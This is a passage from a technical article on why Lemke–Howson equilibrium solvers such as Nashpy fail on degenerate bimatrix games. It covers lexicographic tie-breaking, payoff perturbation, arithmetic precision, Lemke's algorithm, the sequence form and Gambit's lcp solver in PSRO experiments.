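The row player's vector goes wrong for a different reason. The row player's tableau is intact:

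5x₂ + 5x₃ + 3s₄ − 2s₅ = 1
15x₁ − 6s₄ + 9s₅ = 3
−3s₄ − 3s₅ + 15s₆ = 9.

x₂ and x₃ each have exactly one nonzero entry, so both look basic. Both entries are in the same equation, however, and it can determine only one of the two variables. The correct values are x₂ = 1/5 and x₃ = 0, but the routine sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1/5 each, which rescales to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

This reconstruction is a probable explanation because it reproduces the documented output exactly, including the length of each vector. It is still an inference about the two helper functions that choose the pivot row and identify the basic variables.

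If it is right, correcting the ratio test alone would not have been enough. After a valid fourth pivot, r₃ would be basic and x₃ would still look basic, so label 3 would seem to be missing from both players and the loop would fail to stop at an equilibrium. A program can avoid both problems by considering only positive entries in the ratio test, as *Appendix: Integer Pivoting* now recommends, and by keeping its own list of basic variables.

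The vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the easier of the two to mistake for an equilibrium strategy, because it has the right length and sums to one. But if the column player replies with column 4, the row player gets −2/3, while an equilibrium strategy guarantees −1/2. A loop that checks only for "nan" might replace the column player's vector and keep this one.

Identical rows caused both errors, which is a concern for empirical games because the same policy may appear twice. One of Nashpy's unit tests, reproduced by Snyk, uses another game with duplicates: the first two columns are identical in both matrices. Row 2 always gives the row player 0 and the other rows always give −1 or less, so row 2 is in equilibrium with any column strategy. A comment in the test reads, "This is a degenerate game so the algorithm fails." But Lemke–Howson should be able to solve a degenerate game this simple, and the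 duplicate columns can cause the same division of zero by zero.

### What the warning means

The old routine can print a warning that it "has returned probability vectors of incorrect shapes" and that "Your game could be degenerate." A vector's shape here is its length. The routine checks the lengths only after it has finished pivoting, and it never counts best responses or looks for ties. The warning therefore means that the output is malformed, possibly because the game is degenerate, but the routine has not tested for degeneracy.

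The check also misses some malformed output. According to the Nashpy code, the warning appears only if *both* vectors have the wrong length. In Game 3 the row player's vector has three entries, as it should, so the condition is false even though the column player's vector is a single "nan". (The code also compares the length of the column player's vector with the number of rows instead of the number of columns, which matters when the two numbers differ.)

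A missing warning shows neither that the game is nondegenerate nor that the answer is correct. A program that solves Game 2 correctly need not print one, although the game is degenerate. A program that skips the zero ratio in Game 2 and returns row 3 and column 5 would not print one either, because both vectors have the right length. Later versions of Nashpy use a lexicographic tie-breaking rule by default but keep the same check. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Nashpy* lists the addition of a degenerate game that breaks the lexicographic version.

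## Tie-breaking rules that make the algorithm finish

According to von Stengel, Lemke and Howson suggested in 1964 that ties could be avoided by changing the constants in the equations by tiny amounts, so that two ratios are never equal, and following the path of the changed system. A program can follow that path without changing the constants by using the *lexicographic rule*, which compares tied equations one column at a time until one is smaller.

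### Perturbing the constants

Every equation in the first two tableaux has the constant 1. In each tableau, add ε to the first constant, ε² to the second, ε³ to the third and so on, where ε is a small positive number. In Game 2 the equations for s become

s₄ = 1 + ε − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 + ε² − 3x₁ − 6x₂ − x₃.

If we drop label 1, x₁ enters, and the ratios are (1 + ε)/3 and (1 + ε²)/3 instead of 1/3 and 1/3. Since ε² is smaller than ε, the second slack variable, s₅, leaves. The equations become

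x₁ = 1/3 + ε²/3 − 2x₂ − (1/3)x₃ − (1/3)s₅
s₄ = ε − ε² + 4x₂ − 2x₃ + s₅.

Without the perturbation, s₄ stayed basic at zero, and the third pivot had a ratio of zero. With it, s₄ equals ε − ε², which is positive, so x₃ can rise to (ε − ε²)/2 and x moves a tiny distance to a new corner.

The perturbation raises a column's constant from 1 to 1 + ε, which has the same effect as dividing the column player's payoffs in that column by 1 + ε. In Game 2, this lowers the payoffs in column 4 slightly more than those in column 5, so column 5 becomes the only best response to row 1.

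Simpler perturbations can cancel. Suppose a program added ε and 2ε instead of ε and ε². If a later equation contained twice the first perturbation minus the second, they would cancel to 2ε − 2ε = 0, and a basic variable could again be zero. With powers, the same combination gives 2ε − ε², which is positive for small positive ε. More generally, when ε is positive and small enough, a polynomial in ε has the same sign as its lowest-order nonzero coefficient.

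### Comparing rows without choosing ε

To break ties, the program needs only the coefficients of the powers of ε, which the tableau already contains. An actual value of ε would be hard to use. With ε = 0.001, the sixth perturbation is 10⁻¹⁸, which disappears when a program adds it to 1 in standard floating-point arithmetic.

To see why, put all the variables on the left:

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + s₄ = 1 + ε
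3x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ + s₅ = 1 + ε².

On the left, s₄ has coefficient 1 in the first equation and 0 in the second, and ε has the same coefficients on the right. A pivot only multiplies equations by numbers and adds them together, so their coefficients stay equal throughout the run. The same is true of s₅ and ε². The program can therefore leave out ε and ε² and read their coefficients from the columns of the original slack variables.

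```
candidates := equations where the entering variable has a positive coefficient
for each column in (constants, first slack, second slack, ...):
    for each candidate:
        ratio := its entry in this column / its coefficient of the entering variable
    keep only the candidates with the smallest ratio
    if one candidate is left: its basic variable leaves; stop
```

For the first pivot in Game 2, the comparison looks like this:

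| Basic variable | Constant ÷ 3 | s₄ coefficient ÷ 3 | s₅ coefficient ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₄ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| s₅ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The rows agree in the first column, and s₅ has the smaller number in the second, so s₅ leaves. The rule is called "lexicographic" because it compares entries in order, as a dictionary does with letters. In a nondegenerate game, the constants alone always determine which variable leaves, so the rule adds no work.

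### Why the rule always leads to an equilibrium

*Only one variable can leave.* In each tableau, the coefficients of the original slack variables form a square matrix with one row per equation. This matrix starts as the identity, whose rows are linearly independent, and the rows stay independent because every pivot is reversible. If two equations tied in every column, one row would be a multiple of another, which would contradict their independence.

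*The path ends.* In the perturbed system, each basic variable equals a polynomial in ε. The polynomial's coefficients after the constant form a row of the same matrix, and no row is all zeros, so the polynomial is nonzero for small positive ε. The ratio test keeps it from being negative, so every basic variable is positive. There are finitely many tableaux, so a single ε can be small enough for all of them. The perturbed system is therefore nondegenerate, and by the earlier termination proof, the path never repeats and ends with all labels present.

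*The result is an equilibrium of the original game.* We keep the final choice of basic variables and let ε shrink to zero. The basic variables were positive for every small ε, so their limits cannot be negative, and the limits give a point of P and a point of Q. The nonbasic variables remain zero, so the two points together still have all the labels. As in the nondegenerate case, neither vector is zero, because the path never returns to the artificial equilibrium. Rescaling the two vectors therefore gives an exact equilibrium.

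### The rule at work on three games

In Game 2 the rule selects the longer of the two paths described earlier, which ends at the isolated equilibrium.

In Game 3, with label 1 dropped, the tie occurs when y₅ enters. The ratios for r₂ and r₃ are (1 + ε²)/2 and (1 + ε³)/2, so the third row's slack variable, r₃, leaves. The equation for r₂ becomes

r₂ = ε² − ε³ + r₃.

As before, this choice leads to (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

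The rule also solves the 5×5 game on which choosing the lowest-numbered variable made the algorithm cycle forever. When y₆ enters in the second pivot, r₂, r₃ and r₄ tie at 1/14. Their perturbations are ε², ε³ and ε⁴, so r₄ leaves instead of r₂. Two later pivots have a ratio of zero, but the run still ends after 14 pivots. It reaches the same equilibrium as it would if the tie inside the cycle were broken differently.

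### The order of the strategies affects the answer

The powers of ε follow the order of the strategies, so reordering the strategies can change the result. If column 5 comes before column 4 in Game 2, column 5 gets ε and column 4 gets ε². Then s₄ leaves at the tie, and after two pivots the algorithm stops at row 1 and column 4. The players' payoffs there are 3 and 3, compared with 4 and 8/3 at the isolated equilibrium. A policy trained against the first result would face only row 1, which has zero probability in the isolated equilibrium.

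The effect on duplicate rows is easy to predict. Suppose rows i and k have identical payoffs for the row player and row i comes first. Subtracting their equations gives

rᵢ − rₖ = εⁱ − εᵏ,

which is positive. So rᵢ is always positive, and row i is never a best response in the perturbed system. Whichever label the program drops, the final equilibrium gives row i probability zero. If an iterative method adds a second copy of an old policy at the end of its list, the new copy replaces the old one in the equilibrium. This makes no difference if the copies are truly identical. It can matter if they only happened to tie in the simulations.

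A program may use another order or another perturbation. Von Stengel describes a general version in which any matrix with linearly independent rows can supply the coefficients of ε. He also notes that Wilson used the method in 1992 to find equilibria that survive certain perturbations of the game. For an iterative method, it is important to keep the order fixed so that the same matrix and first label always give the same answer.

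### Adding random numbers to the payoffs

A simpler way to remove ties is to add a small random number to every payoff before calling the solver. If the numbers are independent and come from a continuous distribution, the new game is nondegenerate with probability one. This takes one line of code and works with any solver, but the solver then finds an equilibrium of a slightly different game.

The earlier bound for sampling error applies here too. If no entry of the changed matrix A′ differs from A by more than δ, and (x, y) is an equilibrium of the changed game, then for every row i,

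(Ay)ᵢ ≤ (A′y)ᵢ + δ ≤ xᵀA′y + δ ≤ xᵀAy + 2δ.

The middle step holds because x is a best response to y in the changed game. So each player's regret in the original game is at most 2δ. If all the random numbers lie between 0 and δ, the first step doesn't add δ, so the regret is at most δ.

The result is also a *well-supported* approximate equilibrium, in which every pure strategy that a player uses is nearly a best response. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from an approximate equilibrium, in which each player's regret is small. The well-supported condition is stronger because a player with small regret can still use a very bad strategy with a tiny probability. Here, every row in the support of x is a best response in the changed game, so it earns within 2δ of the best row in the original game.

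For simulated payoffs, an error of 2δ is usually negligible. Konicki and colleagues averaged ten simulations to get an estimate of 95.9, and the standard error of that average is about 0.9. If every estimate in a matrix were wrong by at most 0.9, an exact equilibrium of the empirical game could have a regret of up to 1.8 under the true payoffs of the same strategies. Adding random changes of at most 0.001 to the estimates would raise that limit to 1.802.

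But low regret does not determine which equilibrium the solver finds. In Game 2 with label 1 dropped, the result depends on whether column 4 or column 5 receives the larger random number against row 1. If both numbers come from the same distribution, each outcome has probability 1/2. A program that draws new numbers every round may switch between two very different sets of opponents even when the estimated payoffs have not changed. Saving the random numbers with the payoffs prevents this.

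The changes must also be large enough to avoid numerical errors. Adding 10⁻¹⁷ to 3 has no effect in standard floating-point arithmetic. A change of size δ that does register can still be too small, because it may turn a zero coefficient into one of about δ. If the program then pivots on that coefficient, it divides by δ and magnifies earlier rounding errors. With δ = 10⁻⁶, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ can grow to about 10⁻¹⁰, which is harmless, but with δ = 10⁻¹⁴ it can grow to 0.01.

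Randomly perturbing the payoffs does not shorten the long paths of hard games either. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Chen, Deng and Teng that, under a widely accepted assumption, no algorithm finds equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time even after such perturbations.

The lexicographic rule is the better option when the solver offers it, because it gives an exact, repeatable answer and does not require choosing δ. Random numbers are a reasonable substitute when the solver has no reliable rule for ties.

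### Exact arithmetic

The proof for the lexicographic rule assumes that the program can determine whether two numbers are equal. It can do this with integers or fractions if it can store numbers of any length.

That proviso matters for integer pivoting. The number of digits in a tableau's entries can double at each pivot unless the program divides by the previous pivot's coefficient. Without this division, three-digit payoffs can grow to 24 digits after three pivots in the same tableau, but a 64-bit integer holds at most 19. The last step of Nashpy's worked example produces a row containing 9, −3, 24, 0 and 6, which the division would reduce to 3, −1, 8, 0 and 2. With the division, every entry is the determinant of part of the original tableau. In a 20×20 game with positive three-digit payoffs, each entry has fewer than 80 digits, which Python's own integers can store exactly.

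Converting simulated averages to fractions also requires care. The floating-point number for 0.1 is not exactly 1/10 but

3602879701896397/36028797018963968.

tturocy (2023), in *ENH*, a development note for the game theory program Gambit, recalls that exact calculations were extremely slow when payoffs came from floating-point numbers, because the fractions had so many digits. It is better to round each payoff to a few decimal places and convert the decimal itself, so that 95.9 becomes 959/10. Rounding to two places changes each payoff by at most 0.005, so by the bound above it adds at most 0.01 to the regret. Rounding may create new ties, but a solver with exact arithmetic and the lexicographic rule can handle them.

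QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria* documents an exact solver, the Julia function lrsnash, which accepts only integer or fractional payoffs and returns all extreme equilibria.

### Floating-point arithmetic and QuantEcon's ratio test

Floating-point arithmetic is faster, but the program must decide how close two numbers have to be to count as equal. Oyama, in *Source code for quantecon.game_theory.lemke_howson*, gives a complete example from QuantEcon, an open-source library for economics. It makes two such decisions:

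- A coefficient of at most 10⁻¹⁰ counts as zero or negative, so the program does not consider that equation in the ratio test.
- Two ratios that differ by at most 10⁻¹⁵ count as tied.

If the constants tie, the program compares the slack columns in order, skipping the entering variable's column, where every ratio is 1. On Games 2 and 3, it makes the same choices as the calculations above. It also keeps its own list of basic variables, so duplicate strategies cannot cause the mistake that gave the row player (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the old Nashpy output.

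The tolerance for coefficients prevents the program from pivoting on a rounding error, such as the 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ left by 3 × 0.1 − 0.3. The tolerance for ratios lets the program detect ties that rounding would otherwise hide. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic, but their reciprocals differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so the program treats them as tied.

These tolerances do not adjust to the size of the payoffs. Suppose most payoffs are near zero but one combination of strategies has a penalty of −1,000,000. Oyama's program makes all payoffs positive by adding 1,000,001 to each. Payoffs near zero then give ratios of about one millionth, and two such payoffs that differ by d give ratios that differ by about d × 10⁻¹². The program therefore treats payoffs that differ by less than about 0.001 as tied. If it picks the wrong row, the player loses up to 0.001,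 which is probably less than the sampling error. With a penalty of −100,000,000, however, payoffs that differ by 5 would count as tied. Replacing an extreme penalty with a moderate one avoids the problem, if the change does not affect which strategies are worth playing.

The program can also miss a real tie. When ratios are larger than 8, neighbouring floating-point numbers are more than 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so the program recognises a tie only if the two ratios are exactly equal. After several pivots, rounding may separate ratios that should be equal, and the rounding error then determines which variable leaves. The run may still succeed, but the proof that the algorithm cannot cycle requires the same small perturbation throughout the run, and rounding errors can break ties inconsistently from one pivot to the next. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to floating-point programs.

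No single tolerance suits every calculation. QuantEcon's *linprog simplex* linear programming routine, which uses the same kind of ratio test, has looser tolerances of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹³. The newer version of the Lemke–Howson program shares its ratio-test code with this routine, and QuantEcon warns that the method "is subject to numerical instability."

By default, QuantEcon's routine stops after at most a million pivots, which prevents an endless loop. If it reaches that limit, it returns the strategies it reads from the last tableaux, even if they are not an equilibrium. The `converged` field records whether the algorithm finished, but the routine returns this field only if the user requests the full output. A program that calls the routine many times should request the full output.

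### Nashpy's later versions

The main Lemke–Howson routine in Nashpy 0.0.36 has no option for the lexicographic rule. The current routine has one, which is on by default, with a note that it "ensures solutions on degenerate games." Reports that Nashpy fails on degenerate games may therefore be about an old version.

The change apparently took more than one attempt. In the version 0.0.38 notes on Ecosyste.ms, the degenerate game that broke the lexicographic version is listed just before a "Lemke refactor" from the same contributor. The refactor was probably a response to the failure, although the titles alone do not prove it.

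*Nashpy Documentation* (Knight, 2025) describes version 0.0.43 and lists the lexicographic rule as the default, but its page on degenerate games still shows the outdated output for Game 3, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and "nan". Examples in the manual can be run as automatic tests that compare the printed output with what the program returns. The source of that page marks this example to be skipped, so an outdated result can go unnoticed.

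Game 3 is a quick test of an installed solver. Under the lexicographic rule, one of the two identical rows always has probability zero, so all six starting labels should give the same equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the row player's strategy is (1/2, 0, 1/2) if the powers of ε follow the order of the rows and (1/2, 1/2, 0) if they follow the reverse order. The column player's strategy is (1/2, 1/2, 0) in both cases.

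## What a linear complementarity solver does differently

When Nashpy's Lemke–Howson routine halted some of their experiments, Konicki and colleagues switched to `lcp`, a solver in the game theory program Gambit. The name is short for "linear complementarity", the type of problem that Lemke–Howson also solves. When given a payoff matrix, `lcp` runs the Lemke–Howson algorithm.

### A bimatrix game as a linear complementarity problem

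A *linear complementarity problem*, or LCP, is given by a square matrix M and a vector q. The task is to find a vector z such that, with w = q + Mz,

z ≥ 0, w ≥ 0, and zᵢwᵢ = 0 for every i.

The last condition means that at least one variable in each matched pair is zero.

The equations used by Lemke–Howson already have this form. If z consists of x and y, and w consists of the slack variables r and s, then

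r = 1 − Ay
s = 1 − Bᵀx.

Here q contains only ones, and M contains −A, −Bᵀ and zeros. The condition xᵢrᵢ = 0 means that row i is unplayed or a best response, and yⱼsⱼ = 0 means the same for column j. With positive payoffs, the solutions are the rescaled equilibria and the zero vector, which is the artificial equilibrium. Lemke–Howson starts at the zero vector and follows a path to another solution.

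A general LCP solver needs a different version of the problem, because it may simply return the zero vector. To exclude that solution, we can require each player's probabilities to sum to at least one. It also helps to replace payoffs with positive costs, by subtracting every payoff from a number larger than all of them. Let C₁ and C₂ be the two players' cost matrices, and let u and v stand for their lowest achievable costs. The equations are

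r = C₁y − u
s = C₂ᵀx − v
g = Σxᵢ − 1
h = Σyⱼ − 1,

where u is subtracted from every entry of C₁y and v from every entry of C₂ᵀx. All variables are nonnegative, and the matched pairs are xᵢ with rᵢ, yⱼ with sⱼ, u with g, and v with h.

In any solution, u is positive. If it were zero, every entry of r would be positive, so x would be zero and could not sum to one. Since u is positive, g is zero and the row probabilities sum to exactly one. Every row in the support has an expected loss of u, and no row has a smaller expected loss. The same holds for the columns, so each solution is an equilibrium.

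### Lemke's algorithm

Lemke's algorithm, published a year after Lemke–Howson, works on LCPs in general. It adds one extra variable, z₀, to every equation:

w = q + Mz + d z₀.

The vector d has only positive entries and is called the *covering vector* because adding a large enough multiple of it to q makes every entry nonnegative. Any solution of the extended system with z₀ = 0 solves the original problem.

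1. Start with z = 0 and z₀ so large that every entry of w is positive. Lower z₀ until some entry of w reaches zero. That variable leaves the basis and z₀ enters.
2. Let the partner of the variable that just left enter, and apply the minimum ratio test.
3. If z₀ leaves, stop. The current z is a solution.
4. If no basic variable falls, the entering variable can rise forever. The path has ended on a *ray*, and the algorithm stops without a solution.
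5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The rule for choosing the entering variable is the same as in Lemke–Howson. In the economic interpretation of Lemke–Howson, the subsidy corresponds to z₀ but applies to only one strategy.

Two problems with one pair of variables each show both ways the algorithm can stop. Suppose first that w = −1 + 2z. The extended equation is w = −1 + 2z + z₀, so w reaches zero when z₀ falls to 1. Then z enters, and z₀ = 1 − 2z reaches zero at z = 1/2, which is the solution. If the equation is w = −1 − 2z instead, z₀ = 1 + 2z rises with z and the path ends on a ray. This second problem has no solution because −1 − 2z is negative for every nonnegative z.

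The algorithm can also end on a ray when a solution exists. Suppose we drop u, v, g and h and write the game as r = C₁y − 1 and s = C₂ᵀx − 1. Solutions correspond to equilibria after rescaling, so at least one solution always exists. With a covering vector of ones, all entries of r and s reach zero together at z₀ = 1. If r₁ leaves the basis, its complement x₁ enters. Raising x₁ raises every entry of s and changes neither r nor z₀, so no basic variable decreases and the algorithm ends on a ray. The same happens whichever variable leaves first, so this version fails on every bimatrix game.

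### Why the version with u and v never ends on a ray

Suppose it did. Along the ray, every variable changes at a constant rate, and no rate is negative because the ray never ends. Mark the rates with a prime. One variable in each matched pair stays at zero, so the product of their rates is zero. Adding these products over all pairs and substituting the equations for w makes the terms in u and v cancel, which leaves

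0 = x′ᵀ(C₁ + C₂)y′ + z₀′ Σ dᵢzᵢ′.

Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. If every rate in z were zero, only z₀ and w would be changing. That is the ray where the algorithm started, and the path never returns to it. So some rate in z is positive, and therefore z₀′ = 0. Since all costs are positive, x′ or y′ must also be zero.

Take the case y′ = 0. Every entry of r then changes at the rate −u′, so u′ must be zero. If x′ were zero too, v′ would be zero for the same reason and nothing would move. So some row probability rises forever, which makes g positive and u zero. But then

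r = C₁y + d z₀,

and every entry is positive because z₀ is still positive. No row probability can be positive when every entry of r is, which contradicts the assumption that one is rising. The case x′ = 0 is the same with the players exchanged.

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, state the corresponding result for game trees and credit it to Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel. Lemke's algorithm cannot end on a ray if the program first subtracts a large enough constant from all payoffs and breaks ties lexicographically. The lexicographic tie-breaking is necessary because the proof assumes that the path never returns to its start.

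### Lemke's algorithm on the concert game

Lemke's algorithm can meet ties even in a nondegenerate game. In the concert game, let rows 1 and 2 be Bach and Stravinsky, and let columns 3 and 4 be the same choices for the column player. Subtracting the payoffs from 4 gives the costs, and with a covering vector of ones the equations are

r₁ = y₃ + 4y₄ − u + z₀
r₂ = 4y₃ + 2y₄ − u + z₀
s₃ = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − v + z₀
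s₄ = 4x₁ + x₂ − v + z₀
g = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + z₀
h = y₃ + y₄ − 1 + z₀.

Under the lexicographic rule, the later of two tied variables in this list leaves.

| Pivot | Enters | Leaves | Tied with | Value of the entering variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₀ | h | g | 1 |
| 2 | v | s₄ | s₃ | 1 |
| 3 | y₄ | g | | 0 |
| 4 | u | r₂ | r₁ | 1 |
| 5 | x₂ | z₀ | | 1 |

The algorithm stops with x₂ = 1 and y₄ = 1, so both people choose Stravinsky. If s₃ had left at the second pivot and r₁ at the fourth, both would have chosen Bach.

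The ties come from the covering vector. In every bimatrix game, g and h start with the same constant and reach zero together. If h leaves, v enters while x is still zero, so every column appears equally good and all the entries of s tie. A different covering vector can avoid these early ties, but not the ties caused by degeneracy in the game itself.

Chang's cycling examples were for Lemke's algorithm, so a solver based on it needs a tie-breaking rule at least as much as one based on Lemke–Howson. Miltersen and Sørensen write that symbolic perturbation, the idea behind the lexicographic rule, is the only known general remedy. QuantEcon's *lcp_lemke* documents a solver that applies Lemke's algorithm "with the lexicographic pivoting rule", and the QuantEcon source code imports a lexicographic ratio test to do this.

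### Game trees and the sequence form

Many simulated games are trees, in which players move at different times and see some of what has happened. An *information set* is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. A pure strategy specifies an action at every information set, so the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

In Konicki and colleagues' smallest test game, the second player picks one of ten replies after seeing signal A or B, so that player has 10 × 10 = 100 pure strategies. In a larger version, a second signal, C or D, follows the reply, and the first player then picks again from ten actions. The first player then has 21 information sets and 10²¹ pure strategies. Even if we ignore plans for positions that the player's own first action rules out, 1,000 strategies remain.

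The *sequence form* replaces pure strategies with sequences. A *sequence* is a list of one player's actions from the start of the game to some point, and its *realization weight* is the product of the player's probabilities of choosing those actions. In the larger version, the first player has 210 nonempty sequences. Ten contain only a first action, and each combination of first action and signal adds ten more, one for each second action.

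The weights must satisfy linear equations. For example, the weights of the ten first actions sum to one, and the weights of the ten actions that may follow a given first action and signal C sum to the weight of that first action. Expected payoffs still have the form xᵀAy, where x and y now contain realization weights. The equilibrium conditions form an LCP like the one above, but each player has a variable like u or v for every equation on the weights instead of a single such variable. Miltersen and Sørensen note that this LCP has roughly as many variables and constraints as the tree has information sets. The method requires *perfect recall*, meaning players never forget what they knew or did.

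### Which ties the sequence form removes

The sequence form removes duplicate strategies that differ only in parts of the game that the player's own earlier actions make unreachable. It also removes a less obvious source of ties.

Suppose the second player chooses between a and a′ after signal A, and between b and b′ after signal B. Using the plans ab and a′b′ with probability 1/2 each produces the same behavior as using ab′ and a′b with probability 1/2 each. In both cases, the player chooses a with probability 1/2 after A, and b with probability 1/2 after B. But the two mixtures are different mixed strategies in a payoff matrix.

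If the second player is indifferent after both signals, all four plans are best responses. The first player has to satisfy only two equations to make the second player indifferent, which normally takes a mixture of three actions. The matrix game is then degenerate, because a strategy with a support of three has four best responses. This happens even if the payoffs at the ends of the tree are independent continuous random numbers, because the four plans share those payoffs. In the sequence form, each of the four actions has its own weight, and this tie does not arise.

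The sequence form of the tree from Savani and von Stengel has no separate columns for la and lb, but its LCP still has infinitely many solutions, and Lemke's algorithm may encounter other ties.

Solutions in sequence form can also be incomplete. A behaviour probability is the ratio of two realization weights, and that ratio is 0/0 at an information set that the player's own actions rule out. Any behaviour there preserves the equilibrium, but a program may have to fill in the missing probabilities before it can use the strategy.

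A complete strategy may still respond badly to mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen quote an example from Koller and Pfeffer in which a player is guaranteed $1 and gets a chance to win $10,000 if the opponent makes a mistake. A player following an equilibrium strategy may pass up that chance and continue to play for $1. Miltersen and Sørensen address this by requiring every sequence of k actions to have a weight of at least εᵏ, so that every information set can be reached. They treat ε as a symbol, as in the lexicographic rule, and break ties with higher powers of ε so that the two perturbations do not interfere.

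### What Gambit's solver does

Gambit Project's *Equilibrium computation* describes two algorithms under the name `lcp`, and the type of game determines which one runs.

| | Matrix game | Game tree |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Lemke–Howson | Lemke's algorithm on the sequence form |
| Equilibria returned by default | all that Lemke–Howson paths can reach from the artificial equilibrium, including by restarts | one |
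| Arithmetic by default | exact fractions | exact fractions |

The Gambit Project's command-line manual, *gambit-lcp*, explains that the solver can use exact fractions because rational payoffs lead to rational extreme equilibria. It also notes that computing with exact fractions is generally slow and gives floating-point arithmetic as an alternative. In Python, the `rational` option controls the arithmetic, and `use_strategic` makes the solver convert a tree to a matrix game first, according to the Gambit Project's *pygambit.nash.lcp_solve*.

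For many games, `lcp` does not find all Nash equilibria, although Konicki and colleagues describe it as doing so. In the 3×3 game that Oyama tested, two of the three equilibria are connected only to each other, so `lcp` can return only the third. For a game tree, it returns one equilibrium even if there are more. One is enough for double oracle, but an analyst who needs all the extreme equilibria of a matrix game should use Gambit's `enummixed`.

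tturocy describes the code behind `lcp` as some of Gambit's oldest, with about 25 years of developments since. The same code handles fractions and floating-point numbers, so choosing exact arithmetic doesn't change the algorithm. The note also judges that newer programs by von Stengel, Savani and Igwe are almost certainly better at exact calculation.

Gambit's manual gives no tie-breaking rule for either algorithm, and tturocy's note does not mention ties, so only the C++ source code can show whether `lcp` uses the lexicographic rule. Exact arithmetic does not remove the need for such a rule. Lemke–Howson cycled on the 5×5 game even though every calculation was exact, and it did so only because it removed the lowest-numbered variable at each tie.

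That game is a partial test of `lcp`. The solver has to try each label to find every equilibrium it can reach, so it will try label 1, which led to the cycle. If it finishes, it probably does not break ties by the lowest number, but it could still use another rule that cycles on a different game.

### The experiments behind the comparison

Konicki and colleagues wanted to know whether PSRO works better when the empirical game is a tree instead of a matrix; they were not studying solvers. They ran PSRO with both kinds of model on the two games described above and on a third, in which chance and both players act in each of three rounds. Each player in the third game has 3,652 information sets.

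| Test game | Solver for the matrix model | Solver for the tree model |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | `lcp` | `lcp` |
| Two signals | `lcp` | `lcp`, and CFR for comparison |
| Three rounds | `lcp` | CFR |

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) approximates an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly and shifting probability at each information set towards actions that would have done better. Konicki and colleagues used it for the largest trees because Gambit's solvers can become too slow. On the two-signal game, runs with the matrix model finished within six minutes, while runs with the tree model took between three minutes and five hours, depending on the solver. They preferred `lcp` where it was practical because an exact solution adds no error to the regret curves.

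They describe the failures in a short appendix note. They first tried Nashpy's Lemke–Howson routine, which sometimes had trouble in the intermediate rounds of PSRO with either kind of model. Sometimes a run halted because the empirical game was degenerate. They write that Gambit's `lcp` "avoids this problem."

The note defines a degenerate game as one in which a player has infinitely many best responses to the other player's strategy, but this also happens in nondegenerate games such as matching pennies. The note's example is Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which the first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. Kuhn poker is degenerate, because a nondegenerate game has only finitely many equilibria, but it is not one of the three test games.

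The note is a useful report from people who ran the loop, but it does not measure how much better `lcp` is. It omits the number of failures, the matrices that caused them and the Nashpy version. Konicki and colleagues did not run both solvers on the same matrices, and their published regret curves compare models of the game, all solved with `lcp` or CFR.

### Why the switch may have worked

The difference between Lemke–Howson and Lemke's algorithm cannot explain the runs with matrix models, because Nashpy failed on some of these and `lcp` solved them using Lemke–Howson too. Konicki and colleagues presumably used an earlier version of Gambit than the current manual describes, but it very probably worked the same way, since tturocy listed the same two algorithms in a 2023 note and called the code old.

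The input form cannot explain those runs either, since both programs received a matrix. It may have helped `lcp` with tree models, though. Nashpy accepts only matrices, so the program must have converted the tree's estimates into payoffs for each pair of strategies. Strategies that share endpoints then produce exact ties, including the four-way tie described above, even though the simulated payoffs contain continuous noise. Giving the tree directly to `lcp` avoids some of these ties.

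Exact arithmetic is a more plausible explanation for the matrix models, because it prevents the invalid pivots that rounding errors can cause when payoffs are simulated averages. But the old Nashpy routine also fails on Game 3, whose payoffs are all whole numbers. If the earlier reconstruction of that failure is right, exact arithmetic would not correct either of the mistakes that caused it.

The handling of ties is the explanation with the most evidence. Konicki and colleagues attributed the halts to degenerate games. Nashpy's manual documented the failure on Game 3, and its developers later added the lexicographic rule. Either way of breaking the tie in Game 3 leads to an equilibrium, so the explanation must also include the code around the ratio test. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has shown that the matrices that halted the PSRO runs triggered the same faults.

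Switching from Nashpy to Gambit changed the tie handling, the arithmetic and the rest of the code at once, and for trees it also changed the algorithm and the input. Anyone with a collection of games that halted a solver could separate these effects by changing one option at a time:

| Comparison on the same games | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Current Nashpy with `lexicographic` off and on | the tie-breaking rule |
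| Old and current Nashpy, both with `lexicographic` off | other changes to the code |
| Gambit's `lcp` with `rational` off and on | exact arithmetic |
| Gambit's `lcp` on a tree with `use_strategic` on and off | the sequence form together with Lemke's algorithm |

For each run, the analyst should record whether the program finished and then calculate both players' regrets from the original payoffs. Checking only whether the program finished would miss wrong answers that look valid, like the one a faulty ratio test gives in Game 2.

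## Keeping an iterative computation running

The same regret check belongs inside the loop, after every call to the solver, and it takes very little computation. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, write that solving an empirical game takes milliseconds, while estimating a single payoff takes many runs of a network simulator and computing each best response takes a training run. A bad result from the solver can waste those simulation and training runs.

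### What a bad result does to the loop

A crash is the least harmful kind of solver failure if the program saves its policies and payoffs every round, because the analyst can then repair the solver and resume from the last saved round.

A solver that pivots endlessly gives no error message and appears to be working normally. Only a limit on time or pivots ends the run. Some solvers return whatever strategies they have reached when they hit that limit, so the answer can be wrong.

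The effect of "nan" depends on how the training code draws opponents. Suppose the code draws a random number and picks the first policy whose cumulative probability exceeds it. Any such comparison with "nan" is false, so if the probabilities include "nan", the code may never find a policy that qualifies. It then either crashes or picks the last policy on the list, in which case the learner trains against one arbitrary opponent for the whole run.

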